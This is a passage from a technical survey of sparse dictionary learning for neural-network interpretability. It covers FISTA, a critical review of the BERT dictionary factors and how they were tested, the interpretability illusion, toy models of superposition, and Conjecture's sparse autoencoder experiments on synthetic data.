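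1. **Gradient step.** Compute the residual x − Φα, the part of the vector that the current coefficients leave unexplained. Then raise the coefficient of each element that points along the residual and lower the coefficient of each element that points against it: β = α + (1/L)Φᵀ(x − Φα). The number L, which keeps the steps from being too large, is the largest eigenvalue of ΦᵀΦ, as *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (2012) explains for this case. It is larger when the elements overlap more.
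2. **Soft threshold.** Subtract λ/L from every entry of β and replace any negative result with zero. This step accounts for the L1 penalty and the ban on negative coefficients, and it produces exact zeros.
3. **Momentum.** Before the next gradient step, move the coefficients a little further in the direction in which they have just changed.

Without the third operation, this is an older and slower method called ISTA. FISTA's extra move after step k is (tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁ times the latest change, where t₁ = 1 and tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2. This fraction is 0 after the first step, 0.28 after the second and 0.43 after the third, and it approaches 1 as k grows.

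The earlier example of three directions in a plane illustrates the algorithm. If x = 2f₁ and λ = 0.27, the best coefficients are 1.73, 0, 0. L is 1.5, so the threshold is 0.18. Starting from zero, the gradient step gives 1.33, −0.67, −0.67, and the soft threshold turns this into 1.15, 0, 0, so the first pass eliminates the two wrong elements. The second pass raises the first coefficient to 1.54. Momentum then moves it to 1.65, and the third pass brings it to 1.70. Without momentum, the third pass would have reached 1.67.

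FISTA's advantage over ISTA grows with the number of steps. Beck and Teboulle proved that after k steps, ISTA's objective exceeds the minimum by at most a constant divided by k, and FISTA's by at most another constant divided by (k + 1)². After 1,000 steps, FISTA's guarantee is about 250 times tighter. On a small test image with a known solution, FISTA needed 275 steps to get as close as ISTA did in 10,000. Momentum can overshoot, so the objective may rise on some steps. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes a slightly modified version that prevents this.

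FISTA's first pass, starting from zero, computes max((Φᵀx − λ)/L, 0), which is a matrix multiplication, a constant offset and a ReLU. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has the same form, with learned weights, but it makes only one pass. FISTA keeps correcting the coefficients, so it can reduce one element's coefficient once another element accounts for the same part of the vector. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls the one-pass encoder's resulting shortfall the amortisation gap.

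### The dictionary update and the settings

Once FISTA has found the coefficients for a batch, a single step updates the dictionary to reduce the weighted error. Each element moves in the direction of the residuals of the vectors that use it, in proportion to how strongly they use it. Yun and colleagues also divided the step by an estimate of the curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the element moves. They kept only the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, because inverting the full matrix would take a lot of computation. An element with few or weak coefficients in the batch has low curvature, so it takes a larger step for a given slope. As a result, rarely used elements don't lag as far behind.

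Training used batches of 200 vectors and ran 1,000 FISTA steps per batch, although the algorithm usually converged within 300. The 200,000 dictionary updates used 40 million vectors, counting repeats, and 200 million FISTA steps, far more computation than the word factors had needed. Training took about two days on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

The 2021 study tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 for the sparsity penalty and chose 0.27, without giving a criterion. This value can't be compared directly with the one used for word vectors, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the vectors. But it is small compared with the strongest coefficients. One published example has a coefficient of 9.5, which the penalty would have lowered by about 3% if no other active element overlapped with that one.

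The paper does not identify its training text. It was probably WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because the published excerpts contain marks typical of WikiText, such as "@-@" for a hyphen. credwood found that the "sentences" were pieces of the corpus cut by length, often starting or ending in the middle of a sentence. BERT therefore computed the vectors near the cuts with part of their context missing.

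The number of dictionary elements is also missing. Yun and colleagues wrote that there are "typically" more elements than dimensions, which here would mean more than 768, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes their dictionary as non-overcomplete. The highest-numbered factor Yun and colleagues discuss is 322, which is compatible with either account. The size matters for superposition because a dictionary with 768 elements or fewer can't contain more features than the space has dimensions.

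### Dating a factor by its importance score

With one dictionary for all the layers, Yun and colleagues could ask at which depth each factor matters most. They defined the importance score of factor c at layer l as the average of its 1,000 largest coefficients at that layer:

I(c, l) = (1/1,000) × (sum of the 1,000 largest coefficients of c at layer l)

Plotting each factor's score against the layer gives a curve. Some curves peak in the first few layers and then slowly decline, and their factors mostly correspond to a particular meaning of a single word. Others rise gradually and peak after layer 6, and their factors correspond to patterns in phrases or longer passages. Yun and colleagues took the peak to indicate where in the network the factor emerges.

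The curves were fairly smooth. They concluded that a strong feature from the early layers persists with less and less weight as other features join it. This fits with layer normalization, which keeps the vector's size roughly fixed, so each added feature reduces the share of the earlier ones. They also plotted the same score for BERT's raw coordinates and found no particular pattern, so averaging the 1,000 largest values doesn't produce smooth curves by itself.

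An average over 1,000 vectors is weak evidence that a feature persists across layers, because the vectors with the largest coefficients at layer 4 may come from different passages than those at layer 8. If a factor were active only at layer 4 in some passages and only at layer 8 in others, its curve would be high at both layers even though the feature didn't persist in any passage.

Lawson and colleagues found something like this in the Pythia models, a family of open language models that predict the next token. They had expected the hidden units of their shared autoencoder to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, individual units were active at several layers, but on any one token a unit was often active at only one. The variance in the layer at which a unit was active was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within a single token. They suspected that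 the model's directions might shift from layer to layer, but correcting for this with a learned transformation for each layer didn't change the overall pattern.

The result doesn't refute the claim about BERT, because it comes from Pythia and from an autoencoder that kept a fixed number of units active on each vector. Checking the claim requires following the same tokens through the layers, which Yun and colleagues did for one factor, the verb "left".

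The score also doesn't depend on how often a factor is active, so a factor that is strong in 1,000 places gets the same score as one that is equally strong in 100,000. Yun and colleagues could not use the curves to tell phrase patterns from patterns that span a longer stretch of text, because both kinds of factor peak in late layers. They had to read the passages to sort them.

### Which words raise a coefficient

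Passages are harder to interpret for late factors because the coefficient belongs to one token but may depend on words far away from it. To find those words, Yun and colleagues used LIME, a 2016 method for explaining a model's output without looking inside the model. They treated the whole calculation, from the text through BERT and FISTA to one coefficient, as the model to be explained. For a passage in which a factor is strongly active at some token, the procedure is as follows.

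1. Make many copies of the passage, and in each one replace a random selection of tokens with the token that BERT uses for unknown words.
2. Run each copy through BERT and recompute the factor's coefficient at the same position.
3. Describe each copy by a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a token that remains and 0 for one that is masked.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the coefficient from the row, giving each token a weight.

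The fit is a ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights to keep them from becoming large by chance. Copies closer to the original count for more. Closeness is the cosine between a copy's row and a row of all ones, so a copy that keeps k of the T tokens has a closeness of √(k/T), which is 0.71 for half of the tokens and 0.5 for a quarter. The researchers ran the procedure twice, first to find the tokens with the largest weights, positive or negative, and then using only those tokens. They displayed the result by coloring the passage, with a deeper red for tokens that contribute more to the coefficient.

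A negative weight means that masking the token raises the coefficient. Yun and colleagues found such weights hard to interpret and suggested that the word goes against the factor's pattern.

The linear model also can't represent a pattern that depends on a combination of words. Suppose a coefficient is 6 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit, ignoring the ridge penalty, gives each word a weight of somewhat over 2, so it wrongly predicts a moderate coefficient when only one of the words is present. This limitation affects one of the factors Yun and colleagues found with the method's help, which responds to repeated text. The colors can show that both copies of a phrase contribute, but not that the two have to match. In the June 2021 workshop version, they noted that interpretation tools designed for transformers might give better visualizations.

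## What the BERT factors showed and how well they were tested

Yun and colleagues sorted their factors into three levels. A low-level factor corresponds to one meaning of a word, a mid-level factor to a pattern within a phrase or sentence, and a high-level factor to a pattern across a longer passage. For nearly every factor, the evidence is a list of the passages where its coefficient is largest and a name the researchers chose after reading them. They tested only two factors on other text, one for the verb "left" and one for strings of adjectives.

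### The verb "left"

Factor 30 is the best-tested factor. At layer 0, where a word's vector hardly depends on its context, the top five passages mention a man who "left his family", the left wing of a political party, a left hand and a left halfback. By layer 2, most of the top passages use "left" as a verb, though one still mentions a character called Lefty. By layer 4, all of them use it as a verb, and the researchers named the factor "leaving, exiting".

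They checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English with each word's part of speech labeled by hand. Across all the sentences containing "left", they compared the factor's coefficients for the verb with those for other uses. The averages were the same at layer 0, but the verb's was higher at layer 2. At layer 4, a single cutoff could separate the two groups almost completely.

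To measure the separation, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the layer 4 coefficient alone whether "left" is a verb. With only one input, this amounts to choosing the cutoff. They compared it with two part-of-speech taggers that had learned from labeled text:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
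| Factor 30 with a fitted cutoff | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is impressive that one direction, learned without any labels, does as well on this word as a version of BERT trained for the task. But it is a stretch to call it better, as the researchers did. Out of 1,000 uses of the verb, the factor would find 958 and the fine-tuned model 952. They did not report how many sentences they used, or whether they scored the cutoff on sentences they had not used to fit it. (The second omission probably matters little, since a single cutoff can't overfit much.)

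A bigger problem is that the comparison favors factor 30. The taggers have to label every word, while factor 30 only has to handle "left". The researchers, moreover, picked this factor because its top passages contained "left", and they set its cutoff using labels for that word. A fairer comparison would have been with a probe fitted to "left" on the same layer 4 vectors, or with the best of BERT's 768 coordinates, picked in the same way. The result shows that by layer 4 BERT separates the verb "left" from the other uses along one direction, and that the dictionary contains this direction. It doesn't show that dictionary learning beats supervised tagging, or that the other factors separate their words equally well.

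The test also concerns part of speech, which is not quite what the factor's name describes. The 15 top passages in the appendix include one about a man who "left everything to his son" and one about a story its author had "left unfinished". In both, "left" is a verb but does not mean leaving or exiting, so "'left' as a verb" would be a better name.

The other word factors have no such test, and their longer lists in the appendix are messier than the three examples shown for each in the main text. The main text describes factor 16 as "park" used as a person's name. Only six of its 15 passages are about people called Park. Three are about the band Linkin Park, and the rest include the Central Park Zoo and "theme park guests". Factor 33 is meant to represent "light" in the sense of what makes things visible, but its list includes a light-brown Volkswagen and a light-industrial building.

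### Patterns within a sentence

Factor 13, a mid-level factor, responds to measurements followed by a conversion in parentheses, such as 83 °F (28 °C). At layers 4 and 6, its top passages have parentheses but no conversions. Several give the issue number of a journal or an actor's name after a film role. Conversions appear at layer 8 and dominate at layer 10. Yun and colleagues took this to mean that the network builds the pattern gradually from simpler parts.

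For ten mid-level factors, they counted how many of the top 200 passages at each layer fit the factor's name. These are five of the ten:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Nouns in a list | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Institution with its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| US place written as "city, state" | 51.5% | 91.5% | 91% | 77.5% |
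| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These counts are better evidence than a handful of examples, and the researchers deserve credit for including the weak rows. But the counts have no baseline. Unit conversions are rare, so 191 of them in 200 passages can't be a coincidence. The 100% score for "something unfortunate happened" is harder to interpret, because encyclopedia articles are full of wars, illnesses and lost football matches. We can't judge how remarkable that score is without knowing how many randomly chosen passages would also fit the name.

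The passages are also not independent. Of the 15 passages the appendix lists for the "African names" factor, six mention the same man, Mwanga, and some of those are overlapping excerpts from the same text. Two hundred passages may therefore contain far fewer than 200 separate pieces of evidence.

Sometimes a factor's list of passages fits more than one name. The researchers called factor 99 "past tense", and all 15 of its passages contain a past-tense verb, but all 15 also describe a critic, publisher or ratings body judging or releasing something. Six contain the word "ranked", as in a magazine that ranked "Imagine" third among the greatest songs. A factor for reviews and releases would produce the same list as a factor for the past tense. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether the coefficient stays high on past-tense verbs in other kinds of text, such as a report of a battle.

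Counts like these also give only the share of top passages that contain the pattern, not the share of the pattern's occurrences that activate the factor. Factor 13 could miss half of the unit conversions in the corpus and still score 95.5%. The counts ignore weak and moderate coefficients too, where a factor may respond to something else. The Brown corpus test avoids both problems because it used every occurrence of "left", whatever its coefficient.

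### Editing a sentence

Factor 35, named "consecutive adjectives", got a different kind of test. The researchers took one of its top passages, which describes an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", and edited it. They ran each version through BERT and recorded the factor's coefficient at layer 8, along with its coefficient for two other sentences:

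| Sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" and "boring" | 8.2 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Original with three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral words, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Original with three adjectives masked | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence about a game with balloons | 0.0 |

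Yun and colleagues concluded that the closer a sentence is to the pattern, the higher the coefficient. That's broadly right, but the middle of the table doesn't fit the name they chose for the factor. With three adjectives removed, the sentence reads "full of thrilling and sometimes downright silly songs" and scores 7.8, though that is hardly a string of adjectives. The version with neutral words keeps the full string but scores only 6.2. If the factor simply responded to consecutive adjectives, the version with the full string should score higher.

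The factor seems more likely to respond to opinions in reviews, and to respond more strongly when they contain a long string of adjectives. Most of its published top passages come from reviews, and every test sentence with a coefficient above zero describes an album or a book. The sentence about balloons doesn't help settle this, because it contains neither a string of adjectives nor an opinion. A test sentence with a string of adjectives but no opinion, such as a description of a rock sample, would have been more informative.

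Each edit used only one sentence, so some of these differences may be due to that sentence's wording. This was still a good kind of test because its results could count against the researchers' interpretation, and to some extent they do.

### Repeated text and the start of a biography

The researchers called factor 297 a "repetitive pattern detector". In one of its top passages, the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" appears twice. Another repeats a list of airline passenger classes, and a third lists music textbooks with nearly identical titles. These passages have no subject in common, so repetition is a plausible explanation. The researchers suggested that BERT detects at layer 10 when two stretches of text have almost the same vectors, whatever the text is about.

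That would be a much more abstract feature than anything in the work on static word vectors. But almost any encyclopedia passage repeats the name of its subject, and some passages in the appendix contain little more repetition than that. A direct test would be to write a string of random words twice and see whether the coefficient rises, then change one copy and see whether it falls, but the researchers did not report such a test.

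Factor 322 responds to the opening of a biography. The LIME maps, which show how much each word contributes to a coefficient, gave high weights to the person's name, date of birth, relatives and career. The researchers concluded that the factor combines several mid-level patterns into a high-level one. But Wikipedia biographies follow a rigid format, with dates in parentheses after the name and a section headed "Early life", so the factor might represent either the start of a life story or this format. More Wikipedia passages won't show which it is, but a passage from a novel that introduces a character's birth and parents might.

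### The same direction in different text

One month after the BERT study appeared, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how serious this problem can be. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets through the same version of BERT. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector of the marker that BERT places at the start of its input, which is commonly used to represent the whole sentence. They then looked at the sentences with the largest values on individual coordinates, which they called neurons.

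The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events with specific dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each pattern seemed easy to interpret, so anyone who had used only one dataset would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

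To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people read each set of ten sentences and look for a pattern. The readers didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both readers found a pattern in:

- 80% of the sets for neurons
- 82% of the sets for random directions
- 14% of the sets of random sentences

The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets.

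The result for random directions is the most damaging to the practice of interpreting directions by their top examples. A random direction's top sentences look as meaningful as a neuron's, even though nothing in BERT's training or in any dictionary singles that direction out. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this mainly to the geometry of the vectors. Sentences about similar things have similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a new dataset puts a different group of similar sentences at the far end. Some of the patterns probably depended on who was reading, since one reader found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

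They still found some evidence of meaningful directions in BERT. For about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four datasets, far more often than chance would allow. In any single dataset, the share was between 23% and 30%, so most of the patterns found in one dataset do not hold across all four.

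These results don't directly refute the BERT factors, because Bolukbasi and colleagues studied sentence vectors rather than token vectors, and neurons and random directions rather than the elements of a sparse dictionary. They suggested trying token vectors next. But their result makes a readable list weaker evidence, and it makes the missing baseline in the dictionary study a more serious problem. Yun and colleagues wrote that they had tried to interpret BERT's coordinates in the same way and found them meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with patterns in 80% of neurons. The discrepancy may come from the different vectors or from different standards for what counts as a pattern, but we can't tell without counts for coordinates or random directions in the dictionary study.

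The "left" test addresses this problem better than anything else in the study, because it used a different corpus from the one that supplied the top passages and didn't select sentences by their coefficients. The edited album review partly addresses it, because the researchers wrote the variations themselves, but all of them stay close to one passage. The percentages for mid-level factors and the LIME maps don't address it, since both start from top passages in the same corpus.

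### No intervention and no answer key

All of the study's tests relate a factor to the text that activates it. The study never changed a factor's coefficient to see whether BERT's predictions would change. A direction can carry information about the input that later layers don't use, so these tests don't show whether BERT uses the factors. For the unit conversion factor, Yun and colleagues could have masked the converted number, removed the factor from the vectors, and checked whether BERT predicted the number less accurately.

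Tests of this kind came with the sparse autoencoders of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) removed a feature that responds to apostrophes, which mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) set criteria for a useful dictionary. A feature's effects on later layers should agree with the interpretation of what activates it, interpretations should hold on varied data, including examples written to test them, and the dictionary as a whole should account for much of what the layer does. The BERT study offers some evidence on varied data, for two factors, and none on the other criteria, not even a reconstruction error.

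In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that some methods of intervening on activations along chosen directions can also produce interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the method.

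The factors are hard to verify because nobody knows which features BERT has. For example, the top passages for the "light" factor mix several senses of the word. BERT may have separated those senses by layer 4 and the dictionary failed to find the right directions, or BERT may not have separated them yet and the dictionary is accurate. The passages would look the same in both cases. Olshausen and Field tested their method on artificial images with known components, but the BERT study has no comparable check.

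### How later papers treated the study

Conjecture's pilot, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, did run this check on artificial activations. It came out in December 2022 and cites Olshausen and Field but not the BERT study. The omission is a little odd, since the BERT study's full title contains the words "linear superposition", although there they just mean a weighted sum.

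In an informal note written while Anthropic had published only toy-model results, credwood called the BERT study the most promising work to date in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. Cunningham and colleagues built on Conjecture's pilot and acknowledged in one sentence of their paper that their approach was also similar to the BERT study's. A reader of the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, asked about related academic work, and one of the researchers replied that there wasn't much on decomposing activations beyond the work of Yun and colleagues.

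Later papers did not always describe the study accurately. Bricken and colleagues also gave it one sentence, which called its dictionary undercomplete, although the study never gives the dictionary's size. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists the study among the works that proposed using sparse autoencoders, but the study used FISTA and had no autoencoder. The opening list of work on sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) starts in 2022 and leaves the study out, which is fair if the list is about autoencoders in the strict sense.

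## A sparse autoencoder tested on data with known features

In two projects in late 2022, researchers chose the features themselves, so they could check their results against known features, which the BERT study could not do. In September, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features to test whether the networks would store more features than they had dimensions. In December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, a London AI safety company, mixed artificial features into vectors and trained a sparse autoencoder to recover them.

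### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest network that Elhage and colleagues studied receives a list x of feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighting errors on some features more than others. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, so the weights show directly whether the directions overlap.

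With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the strengths were zero. When they were never zero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. With 80% zeros, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. With 90% zeros, it stored all five, spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon needs so many zeros because the network can mistake two active features for a third. Suppose each direction has length 1. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a moderate negative bias removes the two values of 0.31. If the first and third features are both on at strength 1, their sum points along the second direction. These outputs are then 0.19, 0.62,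 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5, so the highest is for the second feature, which is absent. With 90% zeros, exactly one feature is on in 33% of the inputs and two or more are on in only 8%, so such mistakes are rare enough for the extra storage to be worthwhile.

Larger networks, such as one with 80 features in 20 dimensions, behaved similarly. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the networks represented more features than they had neurons. Superposition can therefore support at least some computation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

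### Preventing superposition or decoding it

If superposition makes networks hard to interpret, one could try to train networks without it, or take an ordinary trained network and find an overcomplete set of directions that describes how it stores its features. Elhage and colleagues discussed both strategies, and hybrids that change the network to make the later analysis easier.

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations easily prevented superposition in their small networks, but it raised the loss. They expected a large increase for a language model, because such a model has learned about many rare things, including people as little known as some of the paper's own writers, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

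*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, November 2022) reported a case in which making more neurons monosemantic did not raise the loss. The networks received 64-dimensional vectors that mixed 512 features, and had to output the strength of each feature using one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. A neuron counted as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed response to the individual features. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron.

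The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which presumably filter out interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1, and training produced highly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate they tried. This method was less reliable when the networks had to compute absolute values. It also needs more neurons than there are features, which could be a very large number in a language model, and simple attempts to save computation by making the larger layer sparse raised the loss considerably. Because the method changes how training starts, it doesn't help with models that are already trained.

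Decoding an existing model leaves its performance alone, and Elhage and colleagues described it as a relatively standard sparse coding problem. However, they listed several difficulties:

- Researchers don't know how many features to look for.
- The directions they find are not units of the network, so they still have to work out how the network's weights act on those directions.
- The computation could be enormous. For a large model, the data might be a table with millions of neurons and billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand times as many elements as there are neurons.
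- Nothing in the method reduces the superposition that training has already built into the model.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge chose to decode features from activations with a sparse autoencoder. Yun and colleagues had run up to 1,000 FISTA steps on every batch, which would take a great deal of compute at the scale Elhage and colleagues had in mind. A sparse autoencoder replaces those steps with a single pass through a trained encoder. The pilot first tested whether this method could recover features at all.

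### The artificial activations

The experimenters generated each data vector as

y = Fx

where F is a matrix with 256 rows and 512 columns. Each column is one ground-truth feature, a random direction of length 1. The list x contains 512 strengths, none of them negative and on average about five of them above zero. The autoencoder received only the vectors y, about 15 million of them. The experimenters kept F for scoring the result.

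The 512 features are random directions in 256 dimensions, so they overlap only slightly. Two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value, and a feature's similarity to its closest neighbor is about 0.2. PCA can't recover all the features because it finds at most 256 directions.

Feature frequencies fell off exponentially. On average a feature was on in nearly 150,000 of the 15 million vectors, but the rarest were on far less often. Some pairs of features also occurred together more often than chance would predict, and others less often. Both choices make the task harder in a realistic way. Learning a rare feature does little to reduce average error, and a method may merge correlated features. If two perpendicular features always occur together at strength 1, using one dictionary element for each gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single element halfway between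 them reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of 1.41.

In other respects the data were easy, because they fit the sparse linear model exactly, with no noise and no features stored nonlinearly. Recovering the features from such data is a minimum requirement for the method, and failure would have been a strong argument against using it on a transformer. Success does not show that transformers store their features this way.

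### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients c and its reconstruction z as follows:

c = ReLU(Wy + b)

z = Dc

W and b form the encoder, and D is the decoder. The columns of D are the dictionary elements, so z is a weighted sum of directions, just as in sparse coding. With 512 hidden units, W and D have 131,072 entries each. Training adjusts W, b and D together by gradient descent on

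‖z − y‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by α. Researchers usually fix the length of D's columns for the same reason as in sparse coding.

An L1 penalty does not depend on how activity is spread across the units, as Subramanian and colleagues had objected, so the network can end up with dead units, which no input activates. In the pilot, dead units later helped indicate the right dictionary size for data without known features.

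The bias b helps keep the units for absent features off, as a rough calculation for the 512-feature data shows. Suppose that each row of W is one of the true directions and that five features are on at strength 1. The unit for a sixth feature should output zero, but its input before the bias is added is the sum of five small cosines, typically about 0.14 in size. With a bias of −0.3, about 8 of the 507 units that should be off would still be active, which is more than the five that should be on. With a bias of −0.45, fewer than one would be wrongly active on average, but the encoder would usually miss any feature with a true strength below 0.45.

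Training can improve on this by tilting the rows of W away from directions that would activate the wrong units. Still, each unit's activation depends on one weighted sum and one threshold, regardless of which other units are active.

### How to score a dictionary

The columns of D come out in no particular order, so comparing D with F entry by entry would be meaningless. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge instead took each true feature, found the learned element with the highest cosine to it, and averaged these cosines over all the true features. This is the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For true features f₁ to f₅₁₂ and learned elements dⱼ,

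MMCS = (1/512) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature exactly.

Take two true directions in a plane, at 0 and 90 degrees, and two learned directions at 10 and 45 degrees. The best match for the first true direction is the learned one at 10 degrees, with a cosine of 0.985. The best match for the second is the one at 45 degrees, with a cosine of 0.707. So

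MMCS = (0.985 + 0.707)/2 = 0.846

The average does not show that the autoencoder has nearly found one feature and missed the other. The direction at 45 degrees is an even mixture of both features. If each learned direction were 32 degrees from its own true direction, the average would be almost the same, 0.848, but the autoencoder would have found neither feature. A histogram of the individual cosines would distinguish the two cases.

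MMCS also doesn't penalize extra dictionary elements. Adding a direction at 45 degrees to two true features leaves a perfect dictionary's score at 1, though that direction could mislead anyone who tried to interpret it. On a real model, nobody would know which elements to discard. The matching also isn't one-to-one, so a single learned direction can be the best match for several true features. Later studies often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with a different learned one before averaging.

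The scores are easier to interpret alongside those of untrained dictionaries. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.2 on the pilot's data, and one of 4,096 only slightly more. Pierre Peigné, who worked under Sharkey's supervision, measured scores before training in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*. On similar data with 128 dimensions, the usual random initial dictionary scored below 0.30, while one made from a sample of the data vectors scored about 0.65.

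That is less surprising than it looks, because each data vector is a sum of a few features. A sum of five perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them, and if one feature is stronger than the rest, its cosine is higher. So a dictionary whose entries still mix several features could score 0.65, and only scores close to 1 are good evidence that the dictionary has recovered the individual features.

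### What the autoencoders recovered

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained many autoencoders with different penalties and dictionary sizes, and computed the MMCS of each. Recovery was good for α between about 0.03 and 0.3. The dictionary needed at least as many elements as there were features, and scores stayed high up to about eight times that number, or roughly 4,000 elements.

The tenfold range for α is encouraging, because on a real model nobody can compute the MMCS and pick the best setting. (How to choose the settings without known features is the subject of the next section.)

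The lower limit on dictionary size follows from the metric. A dictionary of 256 elements could match at most 256 of the features exactly, and the others would score about 0.2 by chance, for an average of about 0.6. The metric also partly explains why large dictionaries score well, since MMCS doesn't penalize duplicate or meaningless elements. But the larger autoencoders did find the features, because 4,096 random directions would score hardly better than 512.

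Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then made the data harder in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on work from January and February 2023. They used eight features per dimension instead of two and replaced the exponential decay in the data with a power law, the pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. With 512 features in 64 dimensions, random directions overlap about twice as much as in the original data. The group planned to try more than eight features per dimension next. Peigné's autoencoders, which had exactly as many elements as features, reached an MMCS of 0.99 with both two and four features per dimension.

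The last few hundredths of the score seem to depend on rare features. In a discussion under *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, one of the experimenters noted that starting from data vectors gave Peigné's autoencoders a large head start, but that they reached full recovery at about the same time as the others. The suspected reason is that a random sample of the data contains mostly common features. Peigné tried to extract rare features from the data and add them to the initial dictionary, which helped the score reach 0.99 up to about 10% faster. But the gains varied erratically with the settings, and Peigné warned against reading much into them.

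A reader in the same discussion pointed out that a feature's frequency isn't the same as its importance. The loss rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding activation vectors, so it favors features that are common or strong. It gives no extra weight to a feature that is rare and weak but has a large effect on the model's output. The artificial data can't reveal this problem because they aren't activations from a model, so their features have no effect on any model's output.

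### Replications

In June 2023, Cunningham and Riggs repeated the experiment in *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so they published their own for others to test and extend. They also reported replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

Their replication was not fully independent, because Sharkey answered their questions and Peigné supplied some of the code that generates the data. But the experiment is simple and several people got it to work, so there is little doubt about the basic result. The experiment also had considerable influence. Cunningham and Bricken each later led one of the two best-known 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders in language models.

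### What one pass through the encoder misses

A high MMCS shows that the decoder contains the right directions, but the encoder may still compute the wrong coefficients. The autoencoder has a disadvantage compared with FISTA in computing coefficients.

The three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ from the first section, 120 degrees apart in a plane, illustrate this. Let the rows of W be these three directions and the bias be zero. For the vector f₁, the encoder computes 1, −½, −½, and the ReLU turns this into 1, 0, 0, which is correct. For f₁ + f₂, it computes ½, ½, −1, which becomes ½, ½, 0. These are the correct features at half their strengths. Doubling the rows of W would correct the strengths for f₁ + f₂ but give f₁ alone a strength of 2. FISTA with λ = 0.01 avoids this problem and gives 0.98, 0.98, 0 for f₁ + f₂.

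The amortisation gap measures the shortfall as the difference between the sparse coding loss of the encoder's coefficients and the lowest possible loss. This loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. For f₁ + f₂, it is 0.135 with the encoder's coefficients and 0.020 with the best ones, a gap of 0.115. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best coefficients for every vector.

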